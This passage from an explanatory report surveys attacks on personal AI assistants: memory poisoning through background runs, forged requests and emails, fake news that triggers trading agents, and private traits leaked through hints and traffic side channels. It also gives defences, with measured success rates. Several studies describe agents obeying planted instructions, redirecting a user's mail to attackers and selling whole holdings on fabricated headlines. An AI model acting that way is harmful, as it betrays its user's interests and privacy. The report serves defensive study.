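A fix proposed for OpenClaw on 16 February 2026, after the experiments, would have removed heartbeat turns from the session's transcript when there was nothing to report. Zhang and colleagues only partly welcomed the change, because the model would still process outside material in the same context as the user's conversation.

On 14 March, a developer made a more relevant change by adding an option to run each heartbeat in a fresh session. OpenClaw's *Generated Docs Artifacts* (2026) gives cost as the reason, since a run would use 2,000 to 5,000 tokens instead of about 100,000. In October the option was still off by default. By late November OpenClaw had replaced the heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs, according to its *Heartbeat migration*. But the setup process still creates a job called "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes and still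 shares the main conversation's session unless the owner chooses an isolated run.

No one appears to have directly repeated the heartbeat experiment on these later versions. Newer studies test assistants' memory in other ways, and most focus on planted instructions.

### Instructions written into memory

Memory poisoning attacks put harmful material into an assistant's long-term memory. The material can be a false fact, as in the heartbeat study, or an instruction.

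The security firm LayerX disclosed an attack of the second kind, "Tainted Memories", in October 2025. A user who was logged in to ChatGPT clicked a link to a malicious page, which made the browser send ChatGPT a forged request. The browser attached the user's login automatically, so ChatGPT accepted the request as the user's own and stored the attacker's instructions in its memory. In LayerX's demonstration, the user later asked for help with some code and received a script that would fetch a program from the attacker's server. The instructions were stored with the account, so they applied on all the user's devices. LayerX responsibly withheld the technical details, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge how reliably the attack worked.

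Tainted Memories required a click and an ordinary web flaw, which a company can repair by rejecting forged requests. The heartbeat attack requires neither, because the assistant reads and saves the claim during its normal work. A planted instruction gives the attacker more control, though, because a false fact about taxis does nothing until Lena asks about taxis.

Companies already plant instructions for AI assistants as marketing. Microsoft (2026) described web pages with "Summarize with AI" buttons that contain a hidden request for the reader's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. It isn't clear how many assistants stored the message, but these attempts show that interest in influencing what other people's assistants remember extends well beyond security researchers.

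*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared false facts with instructions on two assistants, OpenClaw and Nous Research's Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw stored an explicit command to remember something in 18% of trials and a plain false fact in 8%. Once stored, the command affected a later session 44% of the time and the fact 6%. Multiplying these rates gives the chance that an item is stored and then affects a later session, which is about 8% for commands and 0.5% for facts. On Hermes, the same calculation gives about 37% for commands and 27% for facts.

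Hermes saves more freely than OpenClaw and copies its memory into every new session. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw consults its memory only when the model calls a search tool, although its template also includes an instruction to read recent notes at the start of a session. The low figure for facts on OpenClaw fits the heartbeat study better than it might seem to, because in that study too the assistant saved nothing until the user asked. However, the test labelled the attacker's text as untrusted in email, Slack and web tasks, and real mailboxes don't have such labels.

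An assistant that stores every email is much more vulnerable. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent misleading emails and calendar invitations to five memory systems, each running on four models. In one example, an email gives a new address for a colleague, and the assistant later sends the user's message to the attacker. Across all combinations, about 98% of the planted items got into memory, and the assistant then did what the attacker wanted about 60% of the time.

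Torres and colleagues also compared emails written as commands with politely worded or purely descriptive ones. When they asked a ChatGPT model to look for prompt injections, it caught 85% of the commands but only 6% of the descriptive versions. Dash and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction with all four detectors they tried. A detector that looks for suspicious orders is likely to miss a false change of address because it doesn't tell the assistant to do anything.

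The most recent of these tests, in *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), used a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna. The researchers planted a single instruction in a tool's output and tracked its effect on later tasks in five memory systems. The instruction affected about 8% of later tasks in the most resistant system and 21% in the least resistant. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation and used instructions refined for each system, the instructions affected at most about 5% of later tasks, and none in one system. A long history seems to dilute planted instructions, much as the nineteen harmless posts diluted the false one. But in one of the systems, 45% of runs still contained at least one successful attack.

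### Separate sessions for background runs

The simplest response to the heartbeat study is to give each background run its own session. An article that the assistant reads during an eleven o'clock run is then not in the context when Lena asks her question at lunch, so it can't directly affect the answer. This makes the assistant somewhat less useful, because an isolated run might not connect a rail strike with the trip Lena mentioned that morning.

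Isolated runs are also not completely separate from the main conversation. OpenClaw's scheduled jobs can keep a private notepad, called scratch, which the model reads and may update on each run. A false claim written there could reappear every half hour without entering the main conversation. In the October version, OpenClaw also passed a meaningful result from a silent heartbeat to the model at the user's next message, even though the user had received no alert. And if the background run can write to the same memory files as the main assistant, a new session will read whatever that run saved. An owner who wants full separation has to restrict the notes as well. Zhang and colleagues recommend isolated background runs but did not test them.

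### A source on every note

Provenance, the record of where information came from, would let Lena's assistant distinguish her words from a stranger's. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that each note include the type of source, the time, the supporting evidence, the confidence level and a history of changes. The software has to record this when it saves the note because, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out, nobody can recover a discarded source later from the wording.

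Labeling a claim as unverified helps only if the assistant acts on the label. When Kwon added an "unverified" tag to the false clearance, two of the five models ignored it completely in one test. A stronger warning not to trust the note stopped the wrong approvals, but the agent then referred every request to a human, including those where the note was correct. Kwon got better results by letting the agent check a second source, a reliable staff directory. The agent then made no wrong approvals on any of the three models tested, but the directory was correct by design. Three news sites that copied the same report would not give Lena's assistant an independent second source.

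*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes the stricter principle that a note should never carry more authority than its source. The assistant could learn from a web page that a taxi company exists, but summarising the page wouldn't be enough to make the company Lena's "usual choice".

Torres and colleagues built and tested rules of this kind, and their middle version shows how hard facts are to stop. A model scores each possible note from 0 to 1 on how clearly its origin is known and trusted (o), how reliable it is (r), how useful it is (u), and how much it resembles an instruction (t). The software then calculates two values:

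- usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r
- vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

The software saves a note if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction in an untrusted email has t = 1 and o = 0.2, so its vulnerability is 0.8 and the software rejects it. A plain fact has t = 0, so its vulnerability is zero whoever sent it. If the model rates the fact as essential, its usefulness is at least 0.6 even with the lowest reliability score, and the software saves it. In the tests with Gemini, this version still let in 70% to 84% of the planted items.

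The strictest version also checks whether a note could change the assistant's behaviour and whether it contradicts other notes. It admitted 15% of the planted items on average with three of the models, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a second check when the assistant retrieves a note substantially reduced the attack's overall success rate, to below 12% on the first three models and 20% on Llama, with little loss of usefulness. However, the attackers in the test didn't know about the defence and didn't try to get around it.

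Even a complete record of sources doesn't show whether a note is true. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) compared a method that traces notes to known false sources with one that judges the statements themselves. With a Llama model, tracing missed 1,524 false assertions, because a note can repeat a falsehood without naming its source. Tracing also flagged 120 notes that asserted nothing false.

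### Expiry dates and user review

An expiry date deals with Kwon's outdated facts more directly than any source label does. A road closure might expire after a day and a hotel's opening hours after a few months, while a relative's phone number could stay until Lena changes it. Once the closure expired, the assistant would have to look it up again before using it. Expiry dates protect less against a deliberate attack, because a false claim is most dangerous while it is new and the attacker can publish it again.

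Old notes don't reliably lose their influence over time, either. In the tests by Yang and colleagues where the assistant moved between different kinds of work, the planted instruction's influence declined in four of the five memory systems. In the fifth, Letta, it stayed at around 15% of tasks after more than 30 further sessions, probably because Letta keeps part of its memory permanently in the context.

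Lena can also review the notes herself. With OpenClaw, she could open the memory files once a week and delete anything strange, but a convincing false fact doesn't look strange. She would be more likely to catch one if the assistant showed her each new note from a background run with a link to its source, preferably before saving it. The list would have to be short, because few people will read forty routine notes every evening.

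Deleting a false note may not be enough if the assistant has already used it. Yang and colleagues found that planted material spread into new notes in all five systems, for instance when the assistant acted on a stored instruction and then recorded what it had done. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that a system can't undo the effects of a bad note without a record of what it derived from that note. If Lena deletes the sentence about the taxi company, her assistant may still have a trip summary that lists the company as the one she used last time.

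## What happens when a false report triggers an action?

A false story in an assistant's memory may have no effect for weeks, but if it triggers a rule the user has set up, it can cause harm within a single background run. Lena has told her assistant to cancel her trip and warn her sister if the news reports a serious attack in the city she is about to visit. Someone else might tell an assistant to sell a company's shares if its chief executive resigns. The user cares about the event, but the assistant has only a report of it, so a false report can trigger the action even if the event never happened.

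A wrong trigger can have four causes:

- Someone plants a false report.
- An outlet makes an honest mistake.
- The report is true, but the assistant misreads it, for example by taking a police exercise for an attack.
- The assistant takes an old story, or one about a different place, for fresh news about Lena's destination.

The right remedy depends on what caused the error. Checking a second newspaper is a good way to catch one outlet's mistake, but it doesn't help much if the assistant misreads both articles in the same way.

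### The Associated Press tweet of April 2013

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, falsely announced two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. According to KQED, the main US share indexes lost about 1% within minutes. Reuters estimated that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost $136.5 billion in value. The Associated Press (2013) issued a correction at 1:12 p.m. The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* reported that prices recovered quickly and the S&P 500 ended the day up 1.04%.

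The $136.5 billion was a brief dip in prices, so it doesn't measure investors' permanent losses. But anyone who sold near the bottom had to pay more to buy the shares back. It isn't clear how much of the selling came from machines. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, raised the question two days later and recalled that the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted a crash of roughly this kind, set off by hackers and automated Twitter accounts.

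The correction came five minutes after the false tweet. An assistant that checks the news every half hour would have had about a one in six chance of running during those five minutes, and most later runs could have found the tweet and the correction together. An assistant that responds to every news alert immediately would have read the tweet before the correction came out.

### Trading agents and false news

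Most experiments on planted reports test trading agents, programs that use a language model to read news and prices and decide whether to buy, sell or hold. The studies below all used simulated trades, and none tested a personal assistant. But the two kinds of system are becoming more alike. Robinhood, a US broker, lets customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts and reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September 2026.

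In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) built a trading system that combined a price forecast with a language model's analysis of headlines. In a simulation using 14 months of past data, it started with $1 million, traded shares in ten large US companies, and earned 19.2%. The researchers then reran the simulation once for each company and each day with news about it, each time altering only that company's headlines for that day, in ways a human reader couldn't see.

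One method used look-alike letters to stop the model from recognising the company's name. It worked on 99% of headlines and lowered the final return by 3.7 percentage points on average. The other added hidden words that made the news seem bad, which lowered the return by 3.2 points on average. The worst single day lowered it by 17.7 points, because one wrong trade changed the money available for later ones. Even then the system made a small profit, so its owner might not have noticed anything wrong.

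In *AutoRedTrader* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues made small changes to real news stories, such as altering a figure, cause or date, and gave them to an agent that traded Bitcoin over 60 days of 2023. The attack changed 27% of the agent's decisions, or 18% when the agent could also compare the news with past prices. Part of the attack altered the agent's instructions, which someone who only publishes news couldn't do. Without that part, the attack changed 23% of decisions.

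The Bitcoin agent's return fell only from 23.5% to 22.3%, and three simpler attacks raised it. A wrong decision can turn out well by luck, so the share of changed decisions poorly predicts the money lost. *TradeTrap* (2025) also found that coordinated fake news reduced one agent's returns, while another agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, kept stable returns even though its decisions still relied on the false stories.

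*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) compared the effects of fabricated news and prompt injection on about 10,000 trading decisions involving 15 US shares. Most of the decisions were made by a simple agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model. Planted instructions changed 14% of decisions, while fabricated news changed 62%. This makes sense because an instruction has to override the agent's task, while a false report only has to look like the news the agent is supposed to act on.

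Two fabricated reports of about 30 words each, one about the arrest of a chief executive, changed the decision on all 15 shares every time. In a small follow-up test, the arrest report stopped working when the researchers removed either the named source or the sense of urgency. Surrounding a false report with up to 240 harmless headlines did not weaken it. Harmless posts did weaken the attack in the heartbeat study, but a trading agent may be more exposed because it acts on a claim without having to save it first.

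On five of the strongest attacks, GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of cases, almost the same rate as the less capable GPT-4o. Both models are old by now, but the same two researchers, Wang and Saxena, had also tested newer, fairly small models in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). They gave each model a holding of 300 shares and a single unsourced headline about an official investigation into the company. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding.

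The researchers also replayed the 2013 tweet. When it named Obama, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. When "the President" replaced the name, Gemini sold in 96% of cases. It had apparently recognized the old hoax from the name, which wouldn't help with a new hoax. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on this tweet and on a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, usually answering that the report needed confirmation. But Luna sold every time when the replayed hoax was a fake company press release from 2000.

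Many agents may also react to the same report at once. Wang and Saxena put 400 of them in a simulated market for one stock, and the false headline caused a crash in every run. The agents' owners lost about 5% of their holdings. Personal assistants that share a news feed might all try to rebook the same flights, although nobody appears to have tested this.

### Misread, outdated and misplaced stories

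An assistant can also get the news wrong without any attacker. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested how well ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed the answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problem, in 31% of answers, was a missing, misleading or incorrect source.

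The EBU (2025) found major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20% of chatbot answers. This figure matters more for Lena's rule, because a missing source would not by itself cancel her trip. But it isn't an estimate of how often the rule would go wrong, because the study tested chatbots answering questions, not a personal assistant that could act on what it read.

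The chatbots were already improving by then. ASIS International notes that a BBC study in February 2025 found significant problems in 51% of answers, compared with 37% in the later EBU study. No full repeat seems to have appeared since, and in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures.

A newer test with a different method gave better results. NPR, the US public radio network, and NewsGuard, which rates news sites, asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on foreign propaganda (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that the chatbots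 mostly corrected the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

This is encouraging, but a chatbot that answers a question weeks after an event can draw on what journalists have established since. Lena's assistant might read the first report minutes after it appears, before anyone has checked it. Correct facts aren't always enough, either. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots had the facts right but failed on context and judgement.

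The closest evidence on old stories comes from *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. Full Fact staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Most answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Lena's assistant could similarly treat last year's transport strike as current, or a strike in another region as local.

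In Wang and Saxena's test with 15 shares, news about the wrong company changed only 7% of trading agents' decisions. Most of those cases involved related businesses, such as a report about Apple that affected a decision on the chip maker Nvidia. Old news may be harder to ignore, because the text that the assistant receives may not include the article's date, whereas the headline usually names the company.

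Honest mistakes by news outlets are the least studied of the four causes, because the trading experiments all used fabricated or altered reports. Such mistakes are also the easiest of the four to analyze with simple arithmetic.

### What one report is worth

Suppose an attack serious enough for Lena's rule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on any given day. Her news site reports every real attack. On 1 in 2,000 of the other days, it mistakenly reports one that didn't happen.

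Over two million days, there would be 2,000 real attacks and about 999 false reports. The chance that any one report is true is therefore

2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 999) ≈ 67%.

The site is wrong on very few days, yet a third of its attack reports are false, because real attacks are rare too.

Suppose a second outlet has the same error rate and does its own reporting. It would repeat the first site's mistake by chance on an average of only about 0.5 of the two million days. When both report an attack, the chance that it is real is about 2,000 ÷ 2,000.5, or 99.98%. But if the second outlet copies everything from the first, it repeats all 999 false reports and the chance stays at 67%. Even occasional copying noticeably lowers the chance, as the table shows.

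| What the assistant has read | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One report | 67% |
| A second report from an independent outlet | 99.98% |
| A second report from an outlet that copies one false report in ten | 95% |
| A second report from an outlet that always copies | 67% |
| Two reports, when an attacker plants both on 1 day in 100 | 9% |

The last row shows why the calculation fails against an attacker. The figure of 1 in 2,000 describes honest mistakes, which happen independently of Lena's plans. An attacker who can create reports can make false ones as common as they like. If they plant the story in both outlets on 1 day in 100, that adds nearly 20,000 false alarms to the 2,000 real attacks. If they plant it every day, the reports are no longer evidence of an attack, and the chance of a real one falls back to 1 in 1,000.

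Lena can't use the outlets' past record to estimate how often an attacker will plant false reports. The attacker may need only one, and can publish it while she is on a plane and can't answer questions. A good record can make an outlet a more attractive target, because people and programs act on what it publishes.

Some attackers stand to profit from a false report. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes a case in which the backers of a false report about the company Farmland Partners had already bet that its share price would fall. Someone else might set off Lena's rule to keep a reporter away from a city.

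### Independent sources

Wang and Saxena point out that a false report of an arrest can have the same wording as a true one, so a filter that examines only the text can't distinguish them. Blocking everything that sounds urgent would also block real breaking news.

The assistant should check a report against a source that gets its information independently. If a news site reports that Lena's flight is cancelled, the airline's booking system is a better check than five other news sites. If the report is about an attack in a city, the assistant could look for a statement on the city authority's website and a report from a journalist at the scene. Someone planting a false report would then have to compromise two separate organisations.

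Checking the name of the source is a much weaker safeguard. Wang and Saxena replayed four real hoaxes, which had spread through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service. They judged that all four would probably have passed a check of the source label. Digital signatures can show who issued a statement, but not whether it is true.

In the simulated market, requiring a second source completely prevented the crash from the false headline, because none existed. When the check failed for a random half of the 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs.

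Asking several AI models for their opinions does not add a source if they all read the same news. When Wang and Saxena had three AI analysts debate before a trade, false reports changed 74% of decisions, compared with 75% for a single agent. The figure fell to 9% when three analysts with different specialities assessed the evidence separately and another model combined their views before the trader acted. This probably worked because the price data contradicted some of the false reports. Lena's assistant might have no such data to check a report of an attack.

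### Waiting before an act that can't be undone

A delay gives an outlet time to correct itself and gives other sources time to report. In 2013, ten minutes would have been enough. How long the assistant should wait depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that the report is true, D the cost of the delay if it is true, and E the cost of acting if it is false. If the truth will be clear by the end of the delay, waiting is better when

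p × D < (1 − p) × E.

With one honest report, p is 67%, so waiting is better as long as the delay would cost less than half as much as the mistake. For example, if wrongly cancelling Lena's trip would cost her $600 and waiting an hour would add $100 to the price of a new ticket, the assistant should wait. If p is 9%, waiting is better even when the delay would cost up to ten times as much as the mistake.

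Delay can be harmful when the report is true and time is short. Seats out of a city may sell out within an hour of a real attack, and waiting might then put Lena in danger. The assistant could take a reversible step, such as reserving a refundable seat, and keep the original booking until it knows more. Traders have even less time to check a report, because the advantage of early news can disappear within seconds or minutes.

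Waiting did not harm investors in Wang and Saxena's simulation, even when the bad news was true. They tested a ten-minute freeze on new orders after a sharp price fall, combined with strict limits on each agent's position and losses. When the share really lost 8% of its value, agents without these controls pushed the price about 10% below its new value, and their owners ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With both controls, the price settled close to the new value. This result depends on prices recovering after panic selling. Waiting can do lasting harm in other situations, such as when it makes someone miss an evacuation flight.

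A delay also doesn't help if no new information arrives in the meantime. An assistant that mistakes an article about last year's strike for current news will probably make the same mistake when it rereads the article an hour later.

### Smaller actions and a question to the user

Limiting the size of each action reduces the damage when the other checks fail. For example, an owner could let the assistant sell at most 5% of a holding in response to any one unconfirmed report. Total sales per day should also be limited, or an attacker could publish several reports to trigger several sales.

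In the simulated market, a rule that stopped an agent from trading after a 3% loss worked well. When the rule instead sold the agent's shares at that point, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each round of sales pushed more agents past their own limits. A personal assistant that reaches a limit should likewise stop and report, without starting another automatic action.

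The assistant can only send Lena's sister a warning or not send one, but it can word the warning to make the uncertainty clear. It could tell her that one news site has reported an attack, give the time and a link, and add that it hasn't confirmed the report. If the story is false, this message is much less harmful than one stating that Lena is in danger.

Asking Lena is probably the best protection against misread and outdated stories. If the request shows the headline, outlet, date and link, she might notice at once that an article is a year old or concerns a different city. But she is no better than the assistant at recognising a well-made false report from a hacked news account. She may also be asleep or on a flight, so the rule has to specify which reversible steps the assistant can take without her answer.

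Lena will also want to know why her trip was cancelled. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), most of the trading systems it reviewed keep no record of which inputs led to each decision. If Lena's assistant saves the article, its source and the time with each triggered action, she can at least find out which report caused the cancellation and correct the rule before her next trip.

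## What do the assistant's data and behaviour reveal about its user?

A log of the articles that led Lena's assistant to act would show anyone else who read it where she meant to travel, what she worries about and whom she would warn first. Much of what an assistant stores or does reveals similar things about its user. Others can learn some of this without planting an instruction or stealing a password. Some of it reaches the company that runs the assistant, some reaches the people Lena writes to, and strangers can pick up some by watching her network traffic.

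### Guesses about things the user never said

Lena hasn't told her assistant that she is looking for a new job. But her calendar contains two lunches marked "private", her phone was near another newspaper's office on both days, and she has been reading about notice periods. A colleague who knew all this would conclude that she is job hunting, and a language model can make the same inference.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models can infer traits such as location, income and sex from the text of comments on real Reddit profiles. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of their top three guesses was right up to 95% of the time. They needed about 1/100 of the money and 1/240 of the time that people needed. Running the comments through anonymisation software first did not prevent the guesses.

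A personal assistant has access to much more than public comments. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built a phone app called PRIVA-SEE that imitates what an advertising company could do with the permissions people grant to apps. In the study, 465 people ran it on their own phones and chose which data to share. The app took at most 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, 5,000 contacts, the phone's current location and ten photos, favouring screenshots and folders with names such as "private". Language models then guessed sensitive traits from this data and gave reasons for their guesses.

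The guesses were often both accurate and invasive, and participants became less willing to share data after seeing them. Even a contact list can be revealing, because people use the "organisation" field to note how they know someone, such as "Tinder" after a man's name. Radway and colleagues used modest hardware and an older open model, Llama 3.3 70B, for part of the work, so they expect real data companies to do better. Lena's assistant also reads all her mail and tracks her location for months, whereas PRIVA-SEE had only one location.

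Advertisements can also reveal information about the user. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) describes tests in which a model guessed people's characteristics from the ads websites had shown them. In one comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro made smaller errors on average than human judges. Guesses also improved when a model had a person's whole ad history instead of a single session. An assistant that browses while logged in as Lena will see ads that companies chose for her, so a page about train times may also contain hints about her income or health.

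These results may exaggerate what a model can do with an ordinary person's data. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) points out that many tests cover only a fixed list of traits and use clean material selected because it contains sensitive information. Real activity is messier, though this objection applies less to PRIVA-SEE, whose data came from phones in daily use. Even with real data, an assistant could wrongly conclude that Lena is ill, when she reads about cancer drugs and bankruptcies because she reports on them. A wrong guess can also do harm if it reaches her employer or an insurer.

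### A written profile of the user

An assistant's inferences about its user matter more once it stores them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Abhisek Dash, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked. About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. Most entries (84%) followed directly from what the user had said. OpenAI's dots start with context from ChatGPT's memory.

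Some assistants are designed to build such a profile. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) introduces Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the screen. From each batch of screenshots, a model records what the user did, what they probably want next and whether to offer help. Coco condenses these records into general statements about the user, links each statement to its evidence and revises it when new evidence arrives. It also learns from the suggestions the user dismisses.

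In a week-long study with ten people, Coco's score for offering help at the right moments rose from 0.20 to 0.52, where 1 would be perfect. A ban on inference would remove this benefit. The model that watches the screen can run on the user's own computer, so the screenshots don't have to leave it. But the part of Coco that carries out tasks can still search the user's profile, so any task that involves writing to someone else could pass on part of it.

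### One fact, several recipients

Suppose Lena writes to her sister that she has a hospital scan on Thursday at ten. The assistant reads the message and adds the scan to her calendar. Later her editor emails to ask whether she can take a call at that time, and the assistant answers for her. The editor only needs to know that she is busy until noon. If the assistant mentions the scan, it leaks private data, even though the editor is one of the two people Lena allowed it to write to.

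The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains the difference. A flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. Judging a flow requires knowing the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the kind of information, and the terms on which the person shared it. In the example, both messages contain the same fact, but Lena told her sister as family and hasn't told her editor.

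Labelling the scan "private" would not be enough, because the hospital's booking desk has to know about it. Lena's list of approved recipients isn't enough either, because it limits who can receive messages but not what each message may contain.

### How much assistants share

Researchers have turned this theory into tests. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier ones. PrivacyLens checks, for example, whether an assistant would tell a manager about an employee's job-search meeting. AgentDAM checks whether an agent enters irrelevant facts, such as a date of birth, on websites. CIMemories tests whether an assistant with long-term memory shares the right facts in settings such as a loan application. All three look for the private fact itself, while *InferPriv* also tests for hints that let the recipient work it out.

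An assistant can reveal a user's illness without mentioning it. For example, an assistant booking a hotel for a user with diabetes might request a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The work contact who arranges the room can then guess that the user has diabetes. The assistant could instead ask whether the room has a refrigerator, without giving a reason.

The researchers invented ten users and gave each a memory of 27 harmless statements, plus three records that pointed to one sensitive trait, such as a pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. The assistant had to answer a routine request about a hotel, a flight, a meal or a work schedule. The researchers counted leaks only where it could do the task properly without those three records. A second model, playing a curious but honest recipient, read only the request and the reply and guessed the trait.

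The recipient might guess correctly by luck, so the researchers repeated each test without the sensitive records and subtracted the result:

leakage by hints = correct guesses with the records − correct guesses without them.

The table shows how often at least one of five replies revealed the trait. "Named" means the reply used a word for the trait, and "guessed" means the trait was among the recipient's top three guesses, after the subtraction.

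| Model | Ordinary instructions: named | Ordinary instructions: guessed | Told to protect privacy: named | Told to protect privacy: guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

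When instructed to protect privacy, three of the models almost never named the trait, but their hints still gave it away in 16% to 25% of cases. A test that searched only for the forbidden words would have passed these models. The hints probably came from trying to help. For example, someone who knows that a traveller sleeps badly will naturally ask for a quiet room away from the lifts.

The rate for a single reply is lower than the table suggests, because each figure covers five chances to leak. But an assistant that writes such messages every week has far more than five chances. The tests used invented users and models with written instructions, not finished products with approval screens. An approval screen may still miss this kind of leak, since a request for a low-sugar breakfast looks harmless to someone checking it quickly.

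### Privacy across the whole system

Lena's assistant could leak her scan even if its model never revealed anything in a message. Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026), in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, argue that testing the model alone misses much of the risk, because a personalised assistant also has a memory, search tools and connections to other services. They describe four ways in which private information can escape, and Lena's scan could pass through all of them:

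- **Data access:** the assistant retrieves the calendar entry when it only needs to find a restaurant, or sends it to an outside search tool.
- **Inference:** it concludes from the scan and some recent reading that Lena may be seriously ill.
- **Behaviour:** it starts to recommend articles about treatment, which a colleague sees on her screen.
- **Composition:** someone combines the call she declined, a cancelled trip and a change in her meal order, none of which means much alone.

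Data that an assistant sends to outside tools is easy to overlook. Salha-Galvan and Xu give the example of a shopping agent that passes a home address to another service. The address never appears in anything the user reads, so a test of the agent's answers would miss the leak. They therefore want auditors to follow the data inside the system over many interactions, and to measure privacy together with usefulness, because an assistant with no access to anything would be perfectly private but useless.

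They also warn against assuming that a privacy guarantee covers more than it does. For example, differential privacy is a mathematical method that can limit how much a model reveals about any one person in its training data, but it does not protect an email that the assistant reads after training.

The paper makes an argument but reports no measurements of its own. Results from Huang and colleagues support part of the argument, because a model can pass a test for direct leaks and still reveal private information about the user through hints. Testing for composition is much harder, since the tester would have to know what each observer has already learned elsewhere.

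### People who never signed up

Radway and colleagues found that their app's guesses also covered people in the participants' social circles, who had never agreed to take part. *Position* (2025), an essay on privacy risks beyond memorised training data, describes how anyone can use a model to infer a bystander's job or ethnic background from ordinary conversation, or to infer where someone took an unremarkable photo.

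A person who avoids AI assistants may still appear in the data of ten friends' assistants. One assistant might have a record of the person's divorce and another of their new flat. The providers don't necessarily combine these records, but each friend's assistant can infer things that the person chose not to tell that friend.

For Lena, this is also a professional problem. A source may tell her something on condition that she not share it. When the assistant summarises the conversation in a note, it may keep the fact but drop the condition, just as it can drop the word "reportedly" from a news story. The assistant may later use the note in a message to her editor, who doesn't know about the condition.

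Wearable devices will collect data about more bystanders. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) points out that smart glasses and always-on microphones collect information about everyone nearby, and calls for designers to treat bystanders' consent as a central requirement. But Lena can consent only for herself, and she can't realistically ask everyone in a café.

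### What encryption leaves visible

When Lena uses hotel wifi, encryption prevents the hotel from reading the data sent between her phone and the assistant's provider, but the hotel can still see how much data is sent and when. An observable by-product like this is called a side channel if it reveals private information.

Many chatbots show an answer word by word, and their servers send each token as soon as the model produces it. The usual encryption scrambles the text but preserves its length:

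size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant.

The sequence of packet sizes therefore reveals the sequence of token lengths. In 2024 Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky trained a language model to turn such sequences back into sentences. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), they reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried only to recognise a conversation's topic from packet sizes and timing. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 phrasings, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to separate the two groups. They scored the classifiers on a combination of precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) and recall (the share of conversations about the topic that are flagged). The combined score was above 97% for 17 of the models,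 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini models, and 71% to 78% for Amazon's Nova models.

McDonald and Bar Or then estimated how well an observer could find conversations on the topic if only about one in 10,000 concerned it. For 17 models, they estimated that the observer could find a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. For several other models, they estimated a precision of just 2.3% when the classifier finds a tenth of the conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the study's total, would produce that figure. It amounts to 4.3 false alarms per 10,000 unrelated conversations, against 0.1 correct finds, and 0.1 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 2.3%. The estimate is fragile because a single question may separate a perfect result from a nearly useless one, and McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise caution about it.

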